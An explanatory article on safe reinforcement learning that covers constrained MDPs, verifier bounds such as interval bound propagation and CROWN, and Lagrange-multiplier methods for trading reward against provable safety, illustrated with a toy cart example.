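# Safe reinforcement learning with a verifier's safety loss and a Lagrange multiplier

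## Reward, constraints and what a verifier can prove

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the controller may do, such as a lane it must keep to or obstacles it must not touch. Most methods judge safety by running the controller and adding up violations. Since about 2022, a smaller group of methods has used a verifier, a program that proves a property for every input in a set, not only the inputs tried. During training, the verifier computes a bound on the worst thing the controller could do. That bound becomes a loss, and the weight on that loss determines how much reward the controller gives up to reduce it. Ideally the weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which adapts during training.

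### Safety as an average

The controller's decision rule is its policy: a function, here usually a neural network, that maps the current state (a robot's position and speed, say) to an action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the standard aim, which is to find the policy with the largest expected return:

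J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here θ denotes the policy's trainable weights, rₜ the reward at step t, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the runs the policy and environment could produce, weighted by their probability.

The usual way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Every step carries a non-negative cost as well as a reward, for example 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside it, and the problem becomes

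maximise J(θ) subject to E[C] ≤ d

where C is the total cost of one run and d is a budget. An algorithm can estimate the return and the cost from the same sampled runs, which explains much of the formulation's appeal.

A policy can keep its average cost within a limit and still have rare runs with very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy whose cost is zero in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in each of the other 10 has a mean cost of 10, so it satisfies the constraint even though one run in ten reaches four times the budget. The paper also evaluates five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, with 100 runs per trained policy. On the one task that all five were tested on, only constrained policy optimisation (CPO) kept its mean cost under the budget, at 19, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139.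 *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness "expectation myopia".

One response is to constrain the tail itself, for instance the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. This is a better target but a hard one to meet. On the same navigation task, none of the constraint settings that Tetteh and Fleming plot brought the tail within budget, and the stricter settings mostly destroyed the return. A tail estimate also comes from sampled runs, so it has the same deeper limitation as the mean.

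A budget of zero would close the gap if the algorithm knew the true average cost, since a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero with probability one. But the algorithm has only an estimate of that average. If a policy crashes in 3% of runs, about one in twenty batches of 100 runs will contain no crashes. Rare events also leave the costs of some states and actions "weakly supported by data", as *BCPPO* (2026) puts it, and those are the costs that matter most here.

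Deliberately searching for failures works better than random sampling, but it can still miss them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a classifier of handwritten digits that looks robust on an image of an eight. A gradient-based attack of 200 steps, restarted ten times, found no small change to the pixels that altered the answer. Exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two. Passing a test is evidence about the inputs tested, and any claim about the rest needs an argument that covers them all at once.

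### Sets in place of samples

A verifier proves safety by computing with sets of states. It begins with a starting set, such as every position between 0 and 0.2, and computes a reachable set for each later step. The reachable set after k steps contains every state that the policy and the environment could take the system to in k steps from any point in the starting set. If no reachable set up to step K, the horizon of the proof, contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for K steps from every starting point.

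Exact reachable sets are impractical to compute for most systems of interest. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls the computation intractable for nonlinear systems under neural-network control. Even for a single pass through a network, exact answers can take a lot of computation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that finding the smallest harmful input change is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero). Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours for a network with 300 neurons.

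So verifiers compute something larger and simpler: an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every state that can occur, and possibly some that cannot. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, state the requirement precisely. Let f be the function that advances the system by one step, and let f# be the verifier's version of it, which takes sets to sets. Then for every set S that the verifier can represent,

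f#(S) ⊇ { f(s) : s in S }

A verifier is sound if the set it computes for each step contains every possible state at that step. If the set for step 3 does, then so does the set for step 4 that the verifier computes from it. The resulting sequence of sets is a certificate, which another program can check without trusting the training run that produced it.

If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. An overlap with the unsafe states is inconclusive, because the policy may be dangerous or the overlapping states may never occur. The gap between the verifier's bound and the true worst case is the bound's looseness, which causes much of the difficulty in training against a verifier.

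### Interval bound propagation, and a cart

The cheapest sound method for neural networks is interval bound propagation (IBP). It encloses the possible values at each layer in a box, meaning one lower and one upper limit per neuron, and pushes the box through the network. Gowal and colleagues write the box as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

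μ' = Wμ + b  and  r' = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. An increasing activation function such as ReLU needs no formula at all, since applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the new ends. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The weak point is |W|. Consider a cart on a line that must stay at or below position 1. At each step the environment adds the policy's action to the position x, and the policy's action is −0.5x + θ: a pull back of half the current position, plus a constant push θ, which is the only thing training can change. The next position is therefore

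x' = x − 0.5x + θ

and the cart starts somewhere in [0, 0.2]. Algebra gives x' = 0.5x + θ, whose largest value, at x = 0.2, is θ + 0.1. The cart is safe for one step whenever θ ≤ 0.9.

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. The position x lies in [0, 0.2] and the pull −0.5x lies in [−0.1, 0], so adding the upper ends gives a bound of θ + 0.2. The cart could reach this bound only if the environment used x = 0.2 while the policy used x = 0. In centre-and-radius form, the radii of 0.1 and 0.05 add up to 0.15, although the terms partly cancel and the true radius is 0.05. The bound is sound, but it proves safety only for θ ≤ 0.8, even though every push between 0.8 and 0.9 is also safe.

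Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, gives the general reason: interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between variables, and the errors grow as they pass from layer to layer. They grow from step to step as well. On the cart, each step halves the true range of positions and multiplies the width of the interval by 1.5, with this result:

| Horizon (steps) | Largest safe push θ | Largest push that interval arithmetic proves safe |
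|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.51 | none, even at θ = 0 |

The safe pushes shrink because a steady push carries the cart further with each step, towards a resting point at 2θ. The provable pushes shrink much faster, purely because of the arithmetic.

Here a person could rescue the proof by simplifying x − 0.5x before starting, but some systems allow no such simplification. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) analyses a two-dimensional system that at each step turns its state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15%, and adds a disturbance of size at most ε. The true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from the origin. But interval arithmetic encloses each turned box in an upright one, which has to be bigger, and after 50 steps the bound has grown to roughly 23,000ε. Numerical analysts have studied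 this problem, called the wrapping effect, since the 1960s. The boxes lose no precision from step to step when all the entries of the transition matrix are non-negative, because then nothing cancels. Feedback control depends on cancellation, so controllers are close to the worst case for interval arithmetic.

### CROWN, and splitting the starting set

CROWN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, gives tighter bounds than IBP by propagating linear formulas through the network instead of numbers. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range of inputs that the neuron can receive. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, the upper line runs from height 0 at −1 to height 3 at 3. CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is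 positive and the lower line where it is negative. The resulting bound is a linear function of the original input, so its maximum over a box of inputs has a closed form.

On the cart, this gives the exact answer. It adds the coefficients of x, 1 and −0.5, before substituting a number for x, so the bound is 0.5x + θ, which is at most θ + 0.1. A real policy contains ReLUs or similar functions, and the gap between the two lines that bound each one makes the result somewhat loose again.

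*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) compares two ways to apply such bounds over several steps. The verifier can compute one step, enclose the result in a box and start the next step from that box, or it can chain copies of the whole loop of policy and environment and bound them together. Restarting takes less computation, but each new box discards the relations between variables, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that repeated one-step bounds can become coarse. Chaining keeps these relations, but the network to be bounded gets deeper with every step.

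More computing time can also tighten the bounds directly. If the cart's starting set is split into two halves and each is bounded by interval arithmetic, the worse of the two bounds is θ + 0.15, half as loose as before. Four pieces give θ + 0.125. Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this splitting, on the inputs or on the on-off states of neurons. One of them, α,β-CROWN, combines it with CROWN bounds whose lines it tunes by gradient ascent. It took first place in the field's annual contest in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The number of pieces grows quickly in high dimensions, which limits how much splitting is practical inside a training loop.

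### Why a bound can train a policy

For a fixed starting set, the verifier's bound is a function of the policy's weights. Tsay points out that IBP uses the same operations as an ordinary pass through the network, namely linear maps and maxima. The bound it computes therefore has a derivative with respect to the weights almost everywhere, which standard machine-learning software can compute by automatic differentiation. CROWN's substitutions are also differentiable almost everywhere.

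The cart shows what this gives. Take as the loss the amount by which the bound exceeds the limit:

L(θ) = max(0, θ + 0.2 − 1)

At θ = 0.85 the loss is 0.05 and its slope is 1, so gradient descent lowers the push to 0.8, where the loss is zero and the property is proved for the entire starting set. This kind of loss is called a verified loss. A penalty computed from sampled runs would already be zero at θ = 0.85, since no run from [0, 0.2] passes 1 in one step.

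Training on a verifier's bound began with image classifiers in 2018, when Gowal and colleagues and several other groups put such bounds in the loss. Their best network had a proved accuracy of about 32% on CIFAR-10 images against pixel changes of up to 8/255. Ladner and colleagues put the state-of-the-art models in the 2026 contest at 35.49%.

Counterintuitively, the loosest bound, interval bound propagation (IBP), is often the best one to train on. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods for training provably robust networks are built on IBP. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to its favourable behaviour in optimisation. Tighter bounds are still used for the final proof. Gowal and colleagues found that training on the interval bound changes the network in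 ways that make the bound tight, so its looseness on an ordinary network is a poor guide to its looseness after such training.

This adaptation may be a drawback for a controller. If training also adjusts the strength of the cart's pull, the action becomes −kx + θ, with k between 0 and 1. The true one-step maximum, θ + 0.2(1 − k), falls as k rises, but the interval bound stays at θ + 0.2. The bound's gradient with respect to k is therefore zero, so it does not push training toward feedback, even though feedback makes the cart safer.

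### The general problem

Let V(θ) be the true worst case of some quantity under the policy with weights θ, such as the furthest position the cart can reach, and let V#(θ) be the verifier's bound on it. Soundness means V(θ) ≤ V#(θ). The training problem is then

maximise J(θ) subject to V#(θ) ≤ Δ

where Δ is the limit. Any policy that satisfies the constraint also satisfies V(θ) ≤ Δ, so the provable policies are a subset of the safe ones. On the cart V is θ + 0.1, V# is θ + 0.2 and Δ is 1. If reward rises with the push, the best safe policy has θ = 0.9 and the best provable one has θ = 0.8. The difference is lost reward that buys no safety under the cart's stated model; a tighter verifier would recover it.

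J is still an average estimated from sampled runs, and no proof covers it, whereas V# is calculated over sets.

Published systems use different constraints. Yang and colleagues minimise an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss while keeping a verifier's loss at or below Δ. The verifier bounds how much reward an adversary could take away by disturbing the policy's observations, so the constraint can concern reward rather than a physical hazard. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) keeps the CMDP's limit on expected cost and also requires proof that the system will stay in the safe region for the first K steps from every state in a starting set.

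### What the proof depends on

A proof of V#(θ) ≤ Δ applies only under certain conditions, and the cart example shows what happens when one fails. Interval arithmetic proves that the push at θ = 0.8 is safe for one step.

The proof applies to a model of the environment. If the real floor slopes and adds 0.15 to every move, a cart that starts at 0.2 ends at 1.05, even though the proof is correct for the model. Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are a known ReLU network, arguing that such networks can represent or approximate many systems. Yang and colleagues learn the model from data, so their guarantees hold with high probability and only within a margin for the model's error. The model also includes assumptions about arithmetic. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to a network computed in exact real numbers and do not extend to the 32-bit version that would be deployed.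 The difference is usually tiny, but it can change the result when the bound is right at the limit.

The starting set matters just as much. From x = 0.5, outside [0, 0.2], the same push takes the cart to 1.05 in one step. A verifier can cover more starting points, but this requires a looser bound or more splitting. It is also easy to quote a proof without its starting set.

What a verifier can prove also depends on the horizon, the number of steps the proof covers. A cart that starts at 0.2 is at 0.9 after one step and at 1.25 after two. A one-step proof can extend to all time if it starts from a region that the system never leaves, which control theorists call forward invariant. With exact arithmetic and a push between 0 and 0.5, a cart anywhere in [0, 1] is still in [0, 1] after the next step, and therefore stays there forever. Finding such a region for a complicated system is hard, and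 many of the systems trained on a verifier's bound use a finite K instead.

Finally, a proof covers only the property as someone wrote it. "At or below 1 after each step" allows the cart to run off the left end of the track, move at any speed, and pass 1 between steps if it returns by the next step. Kushwaha and Biron define safety as never entering an unsafe set, which a person has to specify. If that person leaves out a hazard, a policy with a verified loss of exactly zero can still drive into it.

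## How the Lagrange multiplier sets the price of a constraint

Suppose the cart applies a constant push θ and its reward is −(θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1. Its interval bound, θ + 0.2, stays within the limit only if θ is at most 0.8. The best allowed push is therefore 0.8, which gives a reward 0.04 below the maximum. This is easy to work out when there is only one number to choose, but nobody can read off the answer for a neural network, so training needs a rule that approaches it in small steps. The method of Lagrange multipliers provides such a rule by replacing the limit with a penalty.

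### From a limit to a price

The method charges the policy for every unit by which the verifier's bound exceeds the limit:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ (V#(θ) − Δ)

The price λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier, and L is the Lagrangian. When the bound is below the limit, the charge becomes a credit. For the cart,

L(θ, λ) = −(θ − 1)² − λ (θ − 0.8)

For any fixed λ, this is an unconstrained maximisation. The slope in θ is −2(θ − 1) − λ, which is zero at θ = 1 − λ/2. When λ = 0, the cart pushes at 1. The push falls as λ rises, reaching the limit of 0.8 at λ = 0.4. This value of λ is the optimal multiplier, λ*.

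An exact verifier would accept a push of 0.9, which requires a multiplier of 0.2 and lowers the cart's reward by 0.01. The interval bound lowers the reward by 0.04, so 0.03 of that loss is due to the bound's looseness.

In general, λ* comes from a second optimisation, called the dual problem. Let d(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies for a given λ. A policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so its L is at least its reward. Therefore d(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward possible under the limit, and the dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound lowest. For the cart, d(λ) = λ²/4 − 0.2λ, which is lowest at λ = 0.4, where it equals −0.04. This is also the best reward under the limit, so the duality gap, the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward, is zero.

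*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that d is convex even when the policy's optimization problem is not, because d is a maximum of straight lines in λ. Descent on d therefore leads to its lowest point. Evaluating d is the hard part, because each evaluation requires training a policy.

### What the price measures

Economists call λ* a shadow price, the reward gained per unit of relaxation in the constraint. Moving the cart's limit from 1 to 1.01 allows a provable push of 0.81 and cuts the loss from 0.04 to 0.0361. This gain of 0.0039 is close to λ* times the change in the limit, 0.4 × 0.01. As the limit increases, λ* falls to 0.2 at a limit of 1.1 and to zero at 1.2, where the cart's best push is provable and relaxing the limit further gains no reward.

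The same arithmetic gives the value of a better verifier. Removing 0.1 of looseness has the same effect as relaxing the limit by 0.1. As the limit is relaxed, the multiplier falls from 0.4 to 0.2, averaging 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.1 gives the 0.03 found above. The final multiplier alone, 0.4, times the looseness gives 0.04, an upper bound on what a perfect verifier would recover. This shortcut requires that each extra unit of room under the limit be worth no more than the one before. It also requires an estimate of the looseness, which on a real network varies from policy to policy.

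A multiplier also has units, here reward per unit of distance. If the cart's positions are in metres, switching to centimetres changes λ* from 0.4 to 0.004 without changing the best policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) notes that multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies λ* by ten. It proposes scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, so that the two have equal influence at λ = 1. On a simulated navigation task, this made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. Without such scaling, values of λ from different tasks are hard to compare.

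### Dual ascent on the cart

The slope of d at λ is minus the violation of the policy that is best at that price. Going downhill on d therefore means raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is slack:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (V#(θ) − Δ))

Here η is a step size, and the maximum with zero keeps the rule from paying the policy to break the limit. The name dual ascent comes from the convention of minimising losses, under which the dual function is turned upside down. If the cart takes its best push after every update, two step sizes give the following:

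| Updates | λ (η = 1) | Push | λ (η = 4) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.825 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each update multiplies λ's distance from 0.4 by 1 − η/2, where η is the step size. A step size of 1 halves the distance, a step size of 2 reaches 0.4 in one update, and a step size of 4 keeps λ jumping from one side of 0.4 to the other indefinitely. With a step size of 4, the cart alternates between a push of 1, which can actually take it to position 1.1, and a push of 0.6, which gives up four times as much reward as the limit requires. The average push is 0.8, so the limit would appear to be met in a log of averages.

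The well-behaved run has a smaller problem. Its pushes approach 0.8 from above, so the verifier rejects every one, however long training lasts. Training against a slightly stricter limit, 0.99 instead of 1, fixes this. The fifth update then gives a push that the verifier can prove safe under the original limit.

The right step size is easy to see here only because we know the cart's formula. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, a large starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations.

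### Damping the swings

In practice, training changes the policy only slightly between updates of λ, so λ and the policy always lag behind changes in each other. Stooke and colleagues compare dual ascent to integral control, in which a controller sets its output by adding up all past errors. A heater controlled this way stays on after the room is warm, because the sum is still large, and switches off only after the room has been too hot for a while.

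The cart shows where the swinging comes from. If θ and λ both change gradually, with λ rising at α times the violation, the two rules combine into one equation:

θ″ + 2θ′ + α(θ − 0.8) = 0

where a prime marks a rate of change. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The 2 acts as friction and comes from the curvature of the reward, and α is the stiffness of the spring. Up to α = 1 the push settles without overshooting, while above that it swings around 0.8 as it settles. If the reward were a straight line in θ, there would be no friction and the swings would never die out. In the general version, which goes back to work by Platt and Barr in 1988, the friction depends on the curvatures of both the reward and the constraint. Nothing ensures that it is positive for a neural network.

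Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a PID controller, the standard device of industrial control (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P · v + K_I · S + K_D · r)

Here v is the current violation, S is the running sum of violations (kept at zero or above), and r is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. The rule is ordinary dual ascent when K_P and K_D are zero.

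The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as a violation appears and removes the increase as soon as the violation ends. In the cart example, a proportional term of strength β increases the friction from 2 to 2 + β. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. The sum of violations is still necessary, because at the optimum the violation is zero but the multiplier has to stay at 0.4. Neither term would stop the swings of the cart with η = 4, whose policy responds instantly, because the step is too large. A proportional term would make those swings worse.

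Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots collect reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With a twelve-jointed, four-legged robot, dual ascent made the cost swing repeatedly. Raising K_I to 0.1 removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the long-run return fell. With a K_P of 0.25 or 1, most of the swings shrank to the level of the noise, and the return stayed high over a wide range of K_I. Total violation over training fell on all four tasks at every K_I below 0.1. On one of the harder tasks, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

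Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after a lot of tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with a plain multiplier and 19.9 with no constraint, but the 99th percentile of cost was 83 with PID and 64 with a plain multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances and cancels them, and treats the PID rule as a special case of it. It reports up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost.

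All these experiments measure cost from sampled runs, and Stooke and colleagues had to smooth the proportional and derivative terms because the estimates were noisy. A verifier's bound has no sampling noise, so a derivative term should be easier to use, but the lag between the multiplier and the policy remains.

### How sensitive training is to λ

Adjusting λ during training would be unnecessary if a good fixed value were easy to find. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) tested 25 fixed values of λ on each of four navigation tasks, training policies for ten million steps with ten random seeds per value. The final return and cost both depended strongly on λ. The return kept falling as λ rose above the value at which the cost met its limit of 25, so only a narrow range of λ gave a policy that was within the limit and still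 good at the task.

A revision from March 2026 extends the study to eight tasks and 2,480 training runs. The new tasks give four simulated walking robots a speed limit. The revision also rescales the gradients, as Stooke and colleagues proposed, which should make values of λ easier to compare. The best fixed values were:

| Task | λ* at the looser cost limit | λ* at the stricter cost limit |
|---|---|---|
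| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 |
| Hopper (speed) | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Walker (speed) | 0.53 | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 0.79 | 1.70 |
| Ant (speed) | 0.61 | 1.28 |

The limits were 25 and 10 on the first four tasks, and 400 and 25 on the others. On every task λ* rises as the limit tightens, as it does on the cart. Even at the same limit of 25, and after rescaling, λ* differs about sixfold between Push and Button, so a value tuned on one task would be badly wrong on the other.

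The first version of the study also found that, on these navigation tasks, the return rose almost linearly with the cost allowed. This may explain some of the sensitivity. On a straight line the shadow price is the same everywhere, so any λ below it pushes the policy to the high-cost end and any λ above it pushes the policy to the low-cost end. The policy can settle at the limit only if λ equals the shadow price exactly, and even then every other point on the line scores equally well.

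In the first version, multipliers updated by dual ascent matched the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and earned more reward on Button and Push, though training on Push had not fully converged. Spoor and colleagues attribute the advantage to λ starting at 0.001, which lets the policy learn the task before it comes under pressure to reduce its cost, whereas a fixed λ makes it cautious from the start. In the revision, where λ starts at 1 and training lasts three times as long, neither the best fixed λ nor either of the two update rules is consistently best. The benefit of updating λ is therefore mainly that it avoids the search over fixed values, which took 250 training runs per task.

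The comparison between update rules is harder to interpret. In the first version, adding a proportional term reduced the share of training steps in violation, counted from when the cost first reached the limit, from 44.7% to 17.3% on Circle and from 20.8% to 2.2% on Push. On Button the share rose slightly, from 24.4% to 26.6%, and on Goal the cost never came down to the limit. The study used only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. This K_P is 1/2,500 of the smaller of the two values that Stooke and colleagues highlight. With the cost 25 over its limit, this K_I raises λ by only 0.0025 per update, so a rise of 2.5 takes a thousand updates. The failure on Goal may have occurred because λ rose too slowly, and it is weak evidence about proportional control at ordinary strength.

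### A price for every state

A single λ gives a violation the same weight wherever it occurs. If safety has to hold from each starting state separately, there is one constraint per state and, in principle, one multiplier per constraint. In the cart example, splitting the starting set into halves gives interval bounds of θ + 0.1 for [0, 0.1] and θ + 0.15 for [0.1, 0.2]. Only the second bound limits the push, to 0.85. At the optimum its multiplier is 0.3 and the other's is zero, so the multipliers show which part of the starting set reduces the reward.

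When there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to map each state to its multiplier. Earlier attempts trained this network by dual ascent and ran into strong oscillations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to generalisation: raising the multiplier at one dangerous state also raises it at nearby safe ones, and later updates can erase multiplier values that are still needed.

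Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, with a weight ρ that grows during training up to a cap of 5. This acts much like the proportional term in a PID rule, since it responds to a violation before the multiplier has caught up. ALaM also stops applying dual ascent to the network's weights. For each state x it computes the value that dual ascent would give,

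target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρ F(x))

where F(x) is the discounted cost that the policy is expected to incur from x onwards, and then fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression.

Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five seeds per task and four million steps per run. Averaged over the tasks, ALaM had the best combination of return and cost, and its training curves were much steadier than those of the earlier multiplier network. When they kept the squared penalty but replaced regression with the earlier dual ascent on the weights, oscillations increased and performance fell. They also mapped the learned multipliers around an obstacle. The area of high multipliers in front of it grew as the robot's speed rose, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

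The method's safety is still empirical. The experiments relax the requirement from F(x) = 0 to F(x) ≤ 0.1, which a policy can satisfy with a one-in-ten chance of an immediate violation, and a neural network estimates F. The proof that the multipliers converge assumes that the return is concave in the policy and that F is convex in it. Zhang and colleagues say that the usual way to avoid this assumption is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

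### When no price leads to the best policy

On the cart, the minimum of the ceiling d(λ) equals the best reward under the limit, but this isn't true of every problem. Suppose the motor has only two settings, θ = 0.6 and θ = 1, and the verifier can prove only θ = 0.6 safe. The best reward under the limit is then −0.16. The Lagrangian is −0.16 + 0.2λ for θ = 0.6 and −0.2λ for θ = 1, and d(λ) is the larger of the two. Its minimum is −0.08, at λ = 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.08. Dual ascent never settles on one setting, whatever the step size, because the cart uses θ = 1 when λ is below 0.4, which makes λ rise, and θ = 0.6 when λ is above 0.4, which makes it fall.

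If the constraint concerned only the average, choosing a setting by a fair coin before each run would close the gap exactly, with an average push of 0.8 and an average reward of −0.08. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues generalises this argument to limits on expected, discounted costs, under three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, some policy must satisfy the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition), and every policy must be available, including randomised ones.

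The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected return and expected cost are both linear in these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages. The graph of the best return against the cost limit is therefore concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Every point on the graph then has a supporting line whose slope is the Lagrange multiplier for that cost limit, and the duality gap is zero.

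*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this theorem that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the multipliers. The experiments in which the multipliers oscillated suggest that finding them is less simple than the paper claims.

The mixing step fails for a verifier's bound. A proof for the cart with the coin has to cover both outcomes, so its bound is the worse of the two, 1.2, rather than their average, and the gap of 0.08 remains.

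The same difficulty arises when the worst case is taken over models of the environment. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, require the expected cost to stay within its limit for every transition probability in a given range. They construct an example with two states and two actions in which the duality gap is positive. One action keeps the system in the first state, and the other moves it to the second with a probability known only to lie in an interval. They propose an algorithm that works on the constrained problem directly, without multipliers, but caution that multiplier methods may still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive. Their constraint is on the expected cost under the worst model, so the example gives reason to suspect a gap when the constraint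 uses a verified bound but does not prove that one exists.

The restriction to a particular network is a separate source of trouble. Paternain and colleagues show that if a class of policies can imitate any policy to within ε, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + λB) · ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the cost per step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter problem. With both bounds at 1, λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 2, compared with a largest possible return of 100. That sounds harmless, but the networks in common use output a mean action and sometimes a spread around it, and Paternain and colleagues concede that such policies are generally not universal approximators. A single bell curve cannot represent a coin flip between two distant actions.

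Their experiment shows the effect. A simulated agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and, with 99% probability, avoid the unsafe one. When the policy was exactly optimal for each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With only one gradient step per value, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. Forcing the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

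Where the theory applies, the convergence theorem in the same paper guarantees that after enough updates d(λ) is close to the best possible reward, with an error that depends on the step size and on how well each policy was trained. It does not guarantee that the current policy satisfies the constraint. For example, on the two-setting cart with an average constraint, λ can be almost exactly right while the current push is 1.

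### What each kind of penalty guarantees

Many systems skip the multiplier and give the safety term a fixed weight. How much this matters depends on whether the term is clipped at zero. A plain penalty charges λ(V# − Δ) and credits slack, while a clipped one charges w · max(0, V# − Δ), as the verified loss does. On the cart with a continuous push, they lead to these choices:

| Weight | Push under a plain penalty | Push under a clipped penalty |
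|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.80 |

The plain penalty guarantees efficiency in the sense that if a policy maximises J − λV#, no other policy with an equal or lower bound earns more reward. But the policy's bound may fall on either side of the limit, and if the weight λ is too high, training keeps giving up reward for more safety margin than the limit requires.

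The clipped penalty is zero once the property is proved, so any weight of at least λ* gives the constrained optimum on the cart. It can also work when there is a duality gap. On the two-setting cart, with any clipped weight above 0.8, the policy moves to the provable setting and stays there. But a large weight can cause problems during training. The penalty's slope jumps from zero to w at the limit, so with a weight of 10 and a policy step size of 0.05, a tiny violation moves the push by half a unit. In a neural network, a large weight can also keep the policy at the first provable point it reaches, even when a better one is further away.

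A multiplier removes the need to guess the weight on the safety loss, provided that the problem has no duality gap and the updates converge. The update must use the signed violation, because the clipped loss is never negative and so can't lower λ after an early overshoot. λ also keeps rising if no policy can be proven to meet the limit. For example, interval arithmetic cannot prove the cart safe for six steps even with no push, so if the push cannot be negative, λ grows without bound and the reward stops mattering. A cap on λ prevents this, but a cap below λ* leaves the constraint violated. With a cap of 0.3, training on the one-step cart settles at a push of 0.85.

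With a neural network, all of these rules are subject to the limits of gradient training. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) applies dual ascent to violations of a learned stability condition for a robot arm. It proves convergence only to a KKT point, where the first-order conditions for an optimum hold but a better policy may exist elsewhere. It also relies on a separate filter to enforce the condition by correcting the arm's commands as the arm moves.

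The safety proof for a policy trained on a verified loss comes from running the verifier on the finished weights, so it is equally valid whether λ came from dual ascent or a guess. A poor λ can still sacrifice reward unnecessarily or produce a policy that the verifier rejects.

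## CAROL: a policy trained against a provable lower bound on its reward

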